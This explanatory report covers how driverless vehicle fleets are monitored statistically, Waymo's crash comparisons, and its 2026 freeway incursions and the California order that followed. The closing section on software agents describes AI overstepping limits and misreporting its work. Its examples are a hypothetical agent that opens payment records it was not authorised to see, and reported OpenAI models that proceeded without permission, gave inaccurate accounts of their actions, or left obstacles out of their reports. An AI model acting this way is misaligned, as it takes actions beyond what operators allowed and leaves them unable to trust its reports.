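Collision counts mean little without the number of miles driven in the same conditions. A fleet of vans that has 12 collisions on wet roads in December and four in June has the same collision rate in both months if it drove three times as many wet miles in December. American researchers often lack mileage figures for driverless cars. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the other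 companies' crash rates.

### How the counts can mislead

Requests for help can fall while a monitor misses more problems. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the vans' monitor raised about 1,500 alarms a day and missed seven departures from the envelope. Raising the threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.13% and the alarms to about 300 a day, but the monitor then missed 23 departures. If every alarm leads to a request for help, an operator who tracked only requests would see an 80% drop and take it for an improvement, even though missed departures had more than tripled.

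| Count | How it can fall without the vans becoming safer |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes | Luck, or people with minor injuries not reporting them |
| Near misses | The vans fail to detect the people they nearly hit |
| Fallbacks | Someone has raised the monitor's threshold |
| Requests for help | The vans miss departures, or guess instead of asking |

Requests for help can also increase because the vans have improved. If an update enables them to recognise flooded roads, they will request help at floods they used to drive into.

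Counting near misses is attractive because they are common. Suppose the fleet has 100 near misses for every injury crash, or about 417 a month at the accepted crash rate. If near misses occur independently, an alarm set at 456 a month would go off falsely in about 3% of months and would detect a 20% rise in about 98% of the months when there is one. But the alarm is useful only while near misses and crashes rise and fall together. Salt film on the sensors can raise the crash rate without raising the near-miss count, because a van that does not detect a pedestrian cannot log that it passed too close.

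Of these measures, only the random sample can find mistakes that the vans do not register. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to judge the decisions of a monitor that can either allow a planned manoeuvre or intervene. The vehicle logs each decision with the software version, the conditions and the sensor data behind it. Reviewers apply a rule, fixed in advance, for when the monitor should have intervened, and ignore the monitor's own score. If the monitor allowed the manoeuvre, what happened next usually shows whether that was the right decision. If it intervened, the reviewers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, because a van that brakes and hits nobody may not have needed to brake.

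The sample has to be large. If 1,000 of the 137,000 miles driven each day are chosen at random, they would contain about 1.5 missed departures a month if seven occur each day, and about five a month if 23 occur each day. Reviewers who see only one real mistake in 20,000 miles will probably overlook many of the mistakes, as people do when they search images for rare weapons. The operator can mix in known mistakes to measure what share the reviewers catch.

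### An alarm rule for the fleet

At the accepted rate of one injury crash per million miles, the fleet should have about 4.2 a month. Some months will have more by chance, and if crashes are independent, the formula for tests that allow some failures also gives the probability of this. If the operator investigates every month with nine or more crashes, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of months at the accepted rate, or roughly once every three years. If the true rate doubles, the expected number rises to 8.3, but only about 45% of months will reach nine. An alarm at seven would catch the doubled rate in 73% of months, but it would also go off in 13% of months at the accepted rate.

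The operator has to choose the alarm level in advance because a manager who has just seen nine crashes can usually find a reason to set it at ten. Adding more alarms also makes false alarms more frequent. If the operator watches 20 independent counts, each with a false alarm in 3% of months, there will be at least one false alarm in over 40% of months.

The monthly rule also ignores what happened the month before. Two months with eight crashes each are good evidence of a problem, but neither reaches nine. A cumulative test adds the excess from month to month. The British statistician E. S. Page published a simple version in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which keeps a running score:

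$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 5)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of crashes in month $t$. The operator subtracts five because it lies between the accepted rate of 4.2 crashes a month and the 6.25 expected after a 50% rise. Suppose the alarm triggers when the score reaches six. Monthly counts of 7, 8 and 6 give scores of 2, 5 and 6, so the alarm triggers in the third month, although no monthly count reached nine.

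| True crash rate | Average wait for an alarm at nine in a month | Average wait for the running score to reach six |
|---|---|---|
| As accepted (false alarm) | 37 months | 48 months |
| 50% higher | 5.6 months | 5.0 months |
| Doubled | 2.2 months | 2.4 months |

These waits assume that the score starts from zero. The running score gives fewer false alarms and finds the moderate rise sooner, but takes slightly longer to find the doubling. It is probably the better rule for the vans, although the advantage is modest. Either increase causes about ten extra injury crashes, on average, before the score triggers an alarm. A yearly total is more sensitive to small changes. An alarm set at 63 crashes would go off falsely in about 4% of years and would catch a 50% rise 93% of the time, but by the end of that year the rise would have caused 25 extra crashes.

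Crash counts are a poor way to monitor a rare condition. Driving on wet roads with a film on the sensor covers makes up 1% of the fleet's mileage, or about 42,000 miles a month. At the separate limit for this condition of five injury crashes per million miles, the operator would expect 0.2 crashes a month. An alarm set at two crashes in a month would rarely be false, but even if the true rate were twice the limit, it would trigger in only about 7% of months. The operator would learn much more by counting how many vans fail to detect the dummy at the depot gate each morning.

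### Two measurements of Waymo's crashes

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from IIHS, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers. They started with 1,692 federal crash reports from several companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, events that were not actual crashes, and two reports with unusable descriptions, which left 736 crashes.

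The main difficulty was that companies must report scrapes that no human driver would report. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel, which drove about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes that injured someone, it was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49.

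The result depends heavily on the judgement about calling the police. Of the 736 crashes, 372 had no driver or remote operator recorded, and all of those were Waymo's. Dividing all 372 by the same mileage gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, which is higher than the human rate. That comparison would be unfair to Waymo, but it shows why both rates must use the same definition of a crash.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles.

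| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes counted | Those a person would probably report to the police | Any in which someone reports an injury |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes across the urban area | Police-reported crashes in the counties served, adjusted for unreported crashes and for where Waymo drives |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
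| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts more of its own crashes than the IIHS study does and adjusts the human crash rate upwards, so both rates are about two and a half times those in the study and the percentage reductions nearly match. Part of that adjustment accounts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that part, the human benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

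In San Francisco, the two benchmarks are much further apart, at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues and 6.71 in Waymo's. Adjusting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap is probably geographical. The IIHS study included Oakland and surrounding areas, while Waymo's gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most. Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers by the IIHS benchmark and 90% fewer by its own.

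Weighting by location is fairer in principle, because a taxi in a dense city centre meets more hazards per mile than a suburban commuter. The simpler IIHS benchmark is a useful check because it omits the weighting and still shows a large advantage. However, the two comparisons are not fully independent evidence, because both rely on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage, and an error in either would affect both results.

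### What a good average leaves unmeasured

No one died in any of the 64 crashes. At the human rate in the IIHS study, average human drivers would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and would have a one-in-three chance of being involved in none. Waymo still does not report deaths separately from serious injuries in its larger data set, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison.

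The average also pools every software release. Waymo reported the same figure, 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, in March 2026, in June, and in an earlier data update. If a new release doubled the injury crash rate and the fleet drove 4 million miles a week, the cars would have about 11 extra injury crashes in four weeks, but the published reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

Subtracting successive cumulative totals gives a rough view of the latest quarter. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reported 707 injury crashes avoided by the end of March. By June the total was 841. Waymo therefore avoided about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles during the quarter, down from 3.2 before it. The cars may have driven worse, but Waymo may instead have driven more in places with lower human crash rates, or revised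 its earlier figures. An operator watching its own fleet should compare software releases under the same conditions.

Some differences between conditions cannot be interpreted without exposure data. In the IIHS study, 41% of the Waymo crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. The taxis may perform worse in the dark, or they may do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do. It is unclear which, because the study had no mileage by lighting condition for either group.

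Waymo's categories don't show which vehicle hit the other in rear-end crashes, but Teoh and colleagues do. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times. Their rate of rear-ending others was 91% lower than the human rate. Their rate of being rear-ended was 40% lower, but the confidence interval just includes no difference, so the study cannot rule out that the taxis sometimes stop in ways that surprise the driver behind.

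Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This is a good answer for crashes, but neither comparison counts harm without a crash, such as the 40-minute ambulance delay during San Francisco's power cut. Freeways are also excluded, so the averages don't measure how safely the cars drive there.

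Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than people is still "an unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers' does not by itself make a fleet safe.

### When the software, the place or the traffic changes

The alarm rules assume that the crash rate stays constant until something goes wrong. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changing environments can break this assumption. A new contract or a change in traffic mainly changes how often each condition occurs. If the operator has recorded exposure by condition, it can recalculate the overall failure rate for the new mix, as with the deliveries that moved to the city centre. A new town may also add conditions, such as trams, for which the operator has no rate.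 A software update, however, can change the failure rate in any condition, including those the vans used to handle well.

After an update, the operator can rerun its tests. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that results from monitoring in service should lead to new test scenarios and an updated safety case. For the vans, each mistake found in the random sample could become a test that every later release has to pass.

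Rerunning every test can take days. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) reports that its 224 simulated test cases take 59 hours, and proposes two shortcuts. Engineers first rerun the tests that came closest to failing before the update. When several vehicles behave almost identically in a scenario, engineers run only the most critical test and apply its result to the rest. The first shortcut finds a fault quickly if the update has made an existing weakness worse. A new fault in a scenario that the vans used to pass easily would appear near the end of the list, so engineers should not stop early because the first tests pass.

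### Discarding, reusing or discounting old evidence

Passing new tests still leaves the question of how much the old miles count. In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, proposed a middle course between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. Their example is a vehicle that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer with the same software. They make three assumptions:

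- The assessors are 80% confident, for each season, that the vehicle fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000.
- They are 90% confident that the vehicle is at least as safe in summer as in winter. The support for this is that hazardous scenarios make up 9% of summer driving, compared with 14% in winter.
- The vehicle has had no failures in either season.

The method then finds the lowest confidence, consistent with these beliefs, that the vehicle fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, that confidence is 84.4% without winter evidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. In this example, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario is worth about 12% of a summer one.

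That rate of exchange changes as the winter evidence accumulates. Confidence levels off at a value set by the assumptions, because no amount of winter driving can remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe. The assessors also have to choose the 90% figure and defend it, because the percentages of hazardous scenarios do not determine it.

Suppose the vans have driven 3 million miles in one town without a failure, and their operator wants to show that they meet the injury limit in another town. The table uses the 12% as an illustration.

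| Treatment of the old miles | New failure-free miles needed | Time for the whole fleet | Chance that the vans pass if their rate in the new town is twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 3 million | 22 days | 0.2% |
| Discount to 12% | 2.64 million | 19 days | 0.5% |
| Reuse in full | None | None | 100% |

Discarding the old miles is the safest choice, and here it takes only about three days longer than discounting them. Reusing them in full would eliminate the test, but it would approve the vans however badly they drove in the new town. Discounting matters more for rare failures. It would shorten the 5.5-year test for deaths by 12%, or about eight months.

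The method also depends on whether conditions become easier or harder. Winter driving is reasonable evidence about summer driving because winter is usually harder, but the vans' July test miles should count for very little towards a claim about winter.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for future work. After an update, the assumption that nothing has become worse is harder to defend, because weather records can show that summer has fewer hazards but can't rule out a new fault in the software. Until there is better evidence, the cautious course is to discard the miles driven before the update when assessing any driving it could affect.

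### Failures of unknown type

Old records are also less useful if they omit what kind of failure occurred. The vans' monitor can stop a van needlessly or miss a real departure from the envelope. Suppose a good monitor makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions, nearly all of them needless stops, and misses a departure once in a million decisions. A bad monitor makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions, and half of its mistakes are missed departures. An assessor is 99% confident that the monitor is good, then learns that it has failed once.

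| What the log records | Confidence that the monitor is good |
|---|---|
| A failure of unknown type | 91% |
| A needless stop | 95% |
| A missed departure | 17% |

If the log doesn't record which type of mistake the monitor made, the reliability estimate looks reassuring whichever mistake it was. That estimate is far too optimistic if the monitor missed a departure.

Salako and Muhammad (August 2026) calculated how large this error can become under conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable beliefs that the evidence allows. Their assessors start out 90% confident that a monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions. The assessors assume that each type of failure has a tiny minimum probability, and they want 95% confidence in an upper limit on the failure rate. As long as the monitor never fails, knowing the failure types makes no difference.

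The difference appears after the first failure. If that failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, assessors who know only that it occurred need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence, while those who know its type need about 10 trillion. At ten decisions a second each, the vans would make 10 billion in about seven weeks and 10 trillion in about 139 years.

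If the assessors set a minimum only for the total failure rate, they cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make the particular mistake observed. Their conservative confidence in the monitor then falls to zero, and no later record of success can restore it. This extreme result comes from the weak starting evidence as much as from the failure, so the operator has a reason to measure needless stops and missed departures separately before launch.

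The calculations assume that the log is otherwise correct and that decisions are independent. Successive decisions on the same street are related, so the vans' 10 billion decisions would be weaker evidence than 10 billion independent ones. The calculations also apply only between major changes to the software or its surroundings.

An operator can still use an old log. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every combination of failure types that could have occurred and keeping the lowest result. For the single failure in the table, the operator would report 17% confidence until a reviewer can establish from the sensor data what the monitor did.

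## Restricting a fielded system and restoring its permissions

The vans keep delivering parcels while a reviewer works out what the monitor did, so the operator has to decide what the vans may do until then. Suppose the logs show that the vans drove into a closed road four times in 1,000 encounters. The limit is one in 1,000, and vans exactly at that limit would do so four or more times in only about 2% of such samples. The operator has seven main options, listed from mildest to most severe.

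| Restriction | Time to take effect | Main cost | What it presumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute the vans around closures | Minutes | Longer rounds | The operator knows where the closures are |
| Exclude places or hours | Minutes to hours | Deliveries lost there | The trouble occurs only in those places or hours |
| Lower the speed | Minutes to hours | Slower rounds | The vans detect the hazard, but too late |
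| Put a person on board | Weeks, to hire and train | 1,000 people per shift | The person will notice in time |
| Change the software | Days to months | Engineering, testing and the risk of new faults | Engineers have found the cause |
| Suspend a function, such as driving on main roads | Minutes to hours | Every delivery that needs it | The failure occurs only when vans use that function |
| Withdraw the fleet | Hours, to bring the vans in | All deliveries | Only that parked vans are safe |

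A mild restriction disrupts service less because it relies on more assumptions about the cause. Rerouting protects the vans only from closures on the operator's list, whereas parking them keeps them off every closed road, whatever caused the fault. Severe restrictions can also be quicker to impose than mild ones. The operator can suspend main-road driving the same afternoon, but a software repair may take weeks. If nobody knows the cause, it makes sense to start with a broad restriction and relax it as the investigation rules out explanations.

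A company can exclude an area very quickly. Under California's 2026 rules, emergency officials can send an electronic request for a company to direct its driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Weather limits are harder to get right. Waymo found that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA confirmed in a letter that all affected cars had tighter weather limits and new maps by 20 April, while the repair was still in development. Yet in May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the limits had not kept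 every car away from water.

Lowering the speed would have prevented the vans' winter collision. It would help much less if a van did not recognise a road closure, because the van would still enter the closed road, at 20 mph instead of 30.

A person on board is a weak safeguard against rare mistakes. If a van meets a closure every 5,000 miles, or ten times a year, and mishandles four in every 1,000, its supervisor would have only one mistake to catch in 25 years of driving.

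A software change can fail to fix a problem even when the cause looks clear. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo updated the affected cars in late 2025. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, and most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

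California has also removed Cruise's fleet from driverless service. The State Assembly records that the company lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. An operator withdrawing its own vans should normally have them finish their current manoeuvre and drive to the depot, because 1,000 vans stopping where they are would repeat Baidu's failure in Wuhan.

### Waymo's freeway service in 2026

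Waymo's freeway service went through several of these restrictions in eight months. The company began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, and added Miami and Austin in 2026.

| Dates in 2026 | Known incursions | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures |
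| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped driverless freeway driving nationwide after California's order, and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

The spring figures come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed and later amended. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and plan to fix it. Waymo owns all its cars and can update their software, so no customer had to return one.

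In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. In May, seven of its cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, and the new software began to reach cars on 16 June.

In the version of the recall report that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". According to the amended version of 2 July, the software now recognised freeway construction zones better, gave them a more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo had also improved its procedures for avoiding planned construction zones and enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered one.

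According to the amended filing, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, nine days after the first updates and four days before the last recalled car received one. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives the place and date as Phoenix on 29 July. Waymo may have driven without public passengers first, which would explain the different dates, but this is unconfirmed.

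The incursions then resumed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes the autumn counts from Waymo's November recall documents. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the three incursions on 9 November came three days after Waymo changed its cars' operating domain to reduce their exposure to freeway closures.

Press reports disagree about when the two best-known incidents happened. In one, three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* date these to 5 and 6 November. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places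 both in the previous week, which would fit the three incursions on 9 November. Whichever date is right, three cars entered closed lanes after Waymo had narrowed its limits, but they were the Burlingame cars only if the later date is right. If the earlier date is right, the Burlingame cars were among the first eight, and Waymo narrowed its limits the next day.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway driving in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed two recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic, such as the police officer missing from the vans' envelope. The second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed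 an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo had already finished the update for that recall on 6 November. As of 30 November, it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes and had no confirmed date for returning to the freeways.

### Why the incursions continued

All the cars in the June recall had the repair by 29 June, and new cars receive the latest software, so the cars involved in the autumn incursions almost certainly had it. The June filing attributes the defect to giving other hazards too high a priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. It does not link either cause to particular cars, and its field for describing the cause is blank. Waymo attributes the autumn incursions to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times. The published accounts do not establish whether the old fault survived, a later software release introduced a new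 one, or the cars met a kind of closure that nobody had tested.

The sequence of incursions suggests that each change mainly addressed how cars had previously entered closed sections. After cars missed closure signs at ramps in April, Waymo improved its awareness of freeway closures. In May, cars entered from the adjacent lane, between the cones. Engineers can correct both mistakes and still leave others, because road crews arrange cones, signs, barriers and lorries in many ways.

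The June safeguards also shared a weakness. The car slowed only when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and remote assistance helps little if neither the car nor a helper notices the problem. A failure to recognise the zone could therefore cause the main driving software and the safeguards to fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

The repair probably did not cover the car on Interstate 280. According to the amended filing, the improved response to emergency vehicles applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The police on Interstate 280 were holding traffic back while someone cleared debris from the road, so there may have been no construction zone to detect. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers.

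Narrower limits reduce the number of closures that cars encounter, but they do not make a car better at handling one. Eight incursions in the 37 days to 6 November is about 6.5 every 30 days. If the new limits had prevented four in five encounters and the cars' error rate had stayed the same, there would still have been about 1.3 incursions every 30 days. The limits could have worked largely as intended, and three cars could still have entered closures on one night. Limits based on planned closures also depend on knowing where and when crews will work, and that information can become wrong within minutes if a crew starts early or moves its cones.

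Outsiders cannot tell from the number of incursions whether the June repair lowered the error rate, because they do not know how many closures the cars encountered before and after it. Waymo listed 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and started freeway rides in Austin in September.

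### No collisions, and an order anyway

Waymo responded to the order by saying that the encounters on US 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company also reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane incidents covered by the recall. This evidence is relevant, and Waymo's overall injury record is much better than that of human drivers, but the published comparison excludes freeways.

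Eleven incursions without a collision are too few to show that an incursion is safe. Even if each had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. The true chance may be far lower, but 11 incursions can't establish that. Whether there was a collision also depended on who happened to be behind the cones each time.

The DMV gave two reasons for calling the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Workers, vehicles and equipment were present in the construction zones, and the incursions kept recurring after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The second is the stronger reason to act before anyone is hurt. After the first incursions, Waymo could reasonably argue that it had found the problem and would fix it, but by November its judgement that the cars were ready to return had proved wrong.

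The order also has drawbacks. When Waymo diverted trips from freeways in the summer, eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* warned that rides might take longer. Longer rides on city streets encounter more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, so a freeway ban may move some of the risk to those streets. The restriction is fairly narrow, though. Waymo still runs its street service, which provides over half a million trips a week across all its markets, and can test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

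The DMV could be this selective because rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 let it limit a driverless fleet's size, locations, speed or operating weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The department can also revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard", although the legal publication Inside Global Tech notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The freeway order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore cannot continue the same driving by calling it testing.

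### Three thousand closures

The order lasts until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", which includes evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV's public statement gives no maximum failure rate or required number of trials. The DMV could apply the limit used for the vans, which is fewer than one incursion per 1,000 encounters with a closure, at 95% confidence. By the formula for a test without failures, Waymo's cars would then need about 3,000 independent encounters without an incursion.

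Mileage alone cannot provide this evidence, because it doesn't show how many closures the cars met. Suppose 50 test cars with specialists on board each drive 200 freeway miles a day and meet a closure every 500 miles. They would collect 20 encounters a day and reach 3,000 in 150 days, after 1.5 million miles. If Waymo routed the cars around planned closures, so that they met one only every 50,000 miles, the same 1.5 million miles would include just 30 encounters. Even if the cars handled all 30 successfully, the results would support only the claim that the incursion rate is at most about one in ten.

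A restriction that works therefore also removes most of the evidence needed to lift it. Specialists could make up for this by driving towards scheduled closures, but 50 cars passing the same cones do not provide 50 independent results. Waymo's own incursions came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. A rough correction is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

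where $n$ is the number of encounters, $m$ is the number of cars that meet each closure, and $\rho$ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If seven cars meet each closure and $\rho$ is 0.5, each encounter is worth only a quarter of an independent one, and the test needs about 12,000. If the results are identical, it needs 21,000 encounters at 3,000 different closures.

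The closures also have to resemble those in service. They should include ramps and open lanes, day and night, planned and emergency work, and cones that a passing lorry has knocked out of line. Police traffic breaks need a separate test, which could be done mostly on a track because the breaks are too rare to wait for.

A specialist who takes over before the car reaches the cones prevents the event that the test counts. The tester should treat every such takeover as a failure unless a simulation shows that the car would have stayed out of the coned-off area. Otherwise, a bad system could have a perfect record because the specialist was cautious.

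A limit of one incursion per 1,000 encounters may also be too lenient for a large fleet. If Waymo's cars met 275 closures a day in the autumn, their 11 incursions in 40 days would be one per 1,000. At that rate, the fleet would have about 100 incursions a year. A limit of one per 10,000 would allow about ten a year, but testing it would take 30,000 independent encounters, which the 50 test cars would need more than four years to collect. Waymo would therefore probably have to return with few enough cars that the remaining errors did little harm, before it could prove that it met the stricter limit. Even at one incursion per 1,000 encounters, a tenth of the fleet would have only about ten a year.

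### Who should decide on the return

Waymo knows its software better than anyone else does, and it restricted freeway driving within a day of the May incursions. It also decided when the cars could return in June, and the amended filing gives no test results to support that decision. A company that loses money or customers while its cars stay off the freeway has an incentive to accept weaker evidence than an outsider would. Its engineers may also be too confident in a repair they designed, even if nobody pressures them.

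According to a letter from the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026), the California DMV decides whether driverless vehicles may use public roads and reviews the operational design domain that a company declares. The DMV has the necessary independence, but it may not receive enough detail. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules requires companies to describe how their evidence supports their safety case (assurance case), instead of submitting all the evidence. The DMV also receives monthly or quarterly data and can request information about specific incidents. This may be adequate for routine supervision, but a description does not contain enough information for anyone to check 3,000 encounters.

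The department's reporting categories may also exclude the failure that matters here, in which a car with working sensors mistakes a closed lane for an open one. The department no longer collects every disengagement by a test driver, because it considered the counts uninformative. It now asks for takeovers that respond to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably, and it is unclear whether the specialist's takeover in such a case would count.

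A better arrangement would have the DMV set the limit, the mix of closures and the definition of failure before the test. Waymo would run the test and log every encounter, including the uneventful ones. Reviewers not employed or supervised by Waymo's freeway managers would check every takeover and a random sample of the logs, and the DMV would then decide. The order should also specify what would trigger a new restriction, so that nobody has to negotiate it after the next incursion.

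Any duty manager should be able to suspend a function of the vans on suspicion, because waiting may lead to an injury, while a needless suspension would lose only a day's deliveries. Restoring the function should require evidence and the approval of someone whom the company does not judge by the number of parcels delivered. Requiring more to restore a function than to suspend it also prevents the fleet from switching back and forth while the cause is still uncertain, as hysteresis does in a monitor.

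California's order applies only within the state. Waymo itself imposed the pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and could end it before satisfying the DMV. If it did, road crews in those cities would face the risk that the California test is meant to measure. Successful encounters in Arizona could count towards a return in California only to the extent that crews in the two states close roads in similar ways.

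## Applying the requirements to software agents

A software agent doesn't drive, so whoever fields one has to describe its envelope in terms other than weather and road conditions. Suppose the vans' operator uses an agent to plan rounds, rebook missed deliveries and answer customers. Its declared envelope might look like this.

| Part of the envelope | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | Planning rounds, rebooking, replying to customers | Changing the vans' driving limits |
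| Length of task | Work that a dispatcher would finish in 30 minutes | Longer jobs, unless a person divides them |
| Tools | Route planner, booking system, email | Public websites, software updates for the vans |
| Data | Addresses and delivery times | Payment records, staff files |
| Authority | Rebooking at a customer's request, refunds up to £20 | Larger refunds, deleting records |

Authority needs its own row because a tool usually permits far more than its owner wants the agent to do. Anyone logged in to the booking system can cancel every delivery in the city, but the agent may cancel only the deliveries that customers have asked it to cancel. Most limits on a van follow from what it can do safely, whereas an agent may be able to read payment records and still not be authorised to open them.

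### Doing the job by a forbidden route

Suppose a customer has moved and their parcel has been returned. An agent that resends it to the wrong street lacks competence. If the agent instead finds the right address in payment records it was not authorized to open, it has done the job well but exceeded its authority. It would still pass a test that checks only whether the parcel arrived.

A more capable model may make fewer mistakes but also find more forbidden ways to finish a task. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in internal tests the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rai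 (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on scope, authorisation and reporting, and that there is a trade-off. That is plausible, because training that rewards persistence may not teach an agent to distinguish obstacles it should work around, such as a broken link, from those it should respect, such as a refused permission.

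OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performs about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as intended, but is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An operator who relies only on the agent's summary would therefore be less likely to learn of those obstacles with the newer model.

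### How the required reliability shrinks the envelope

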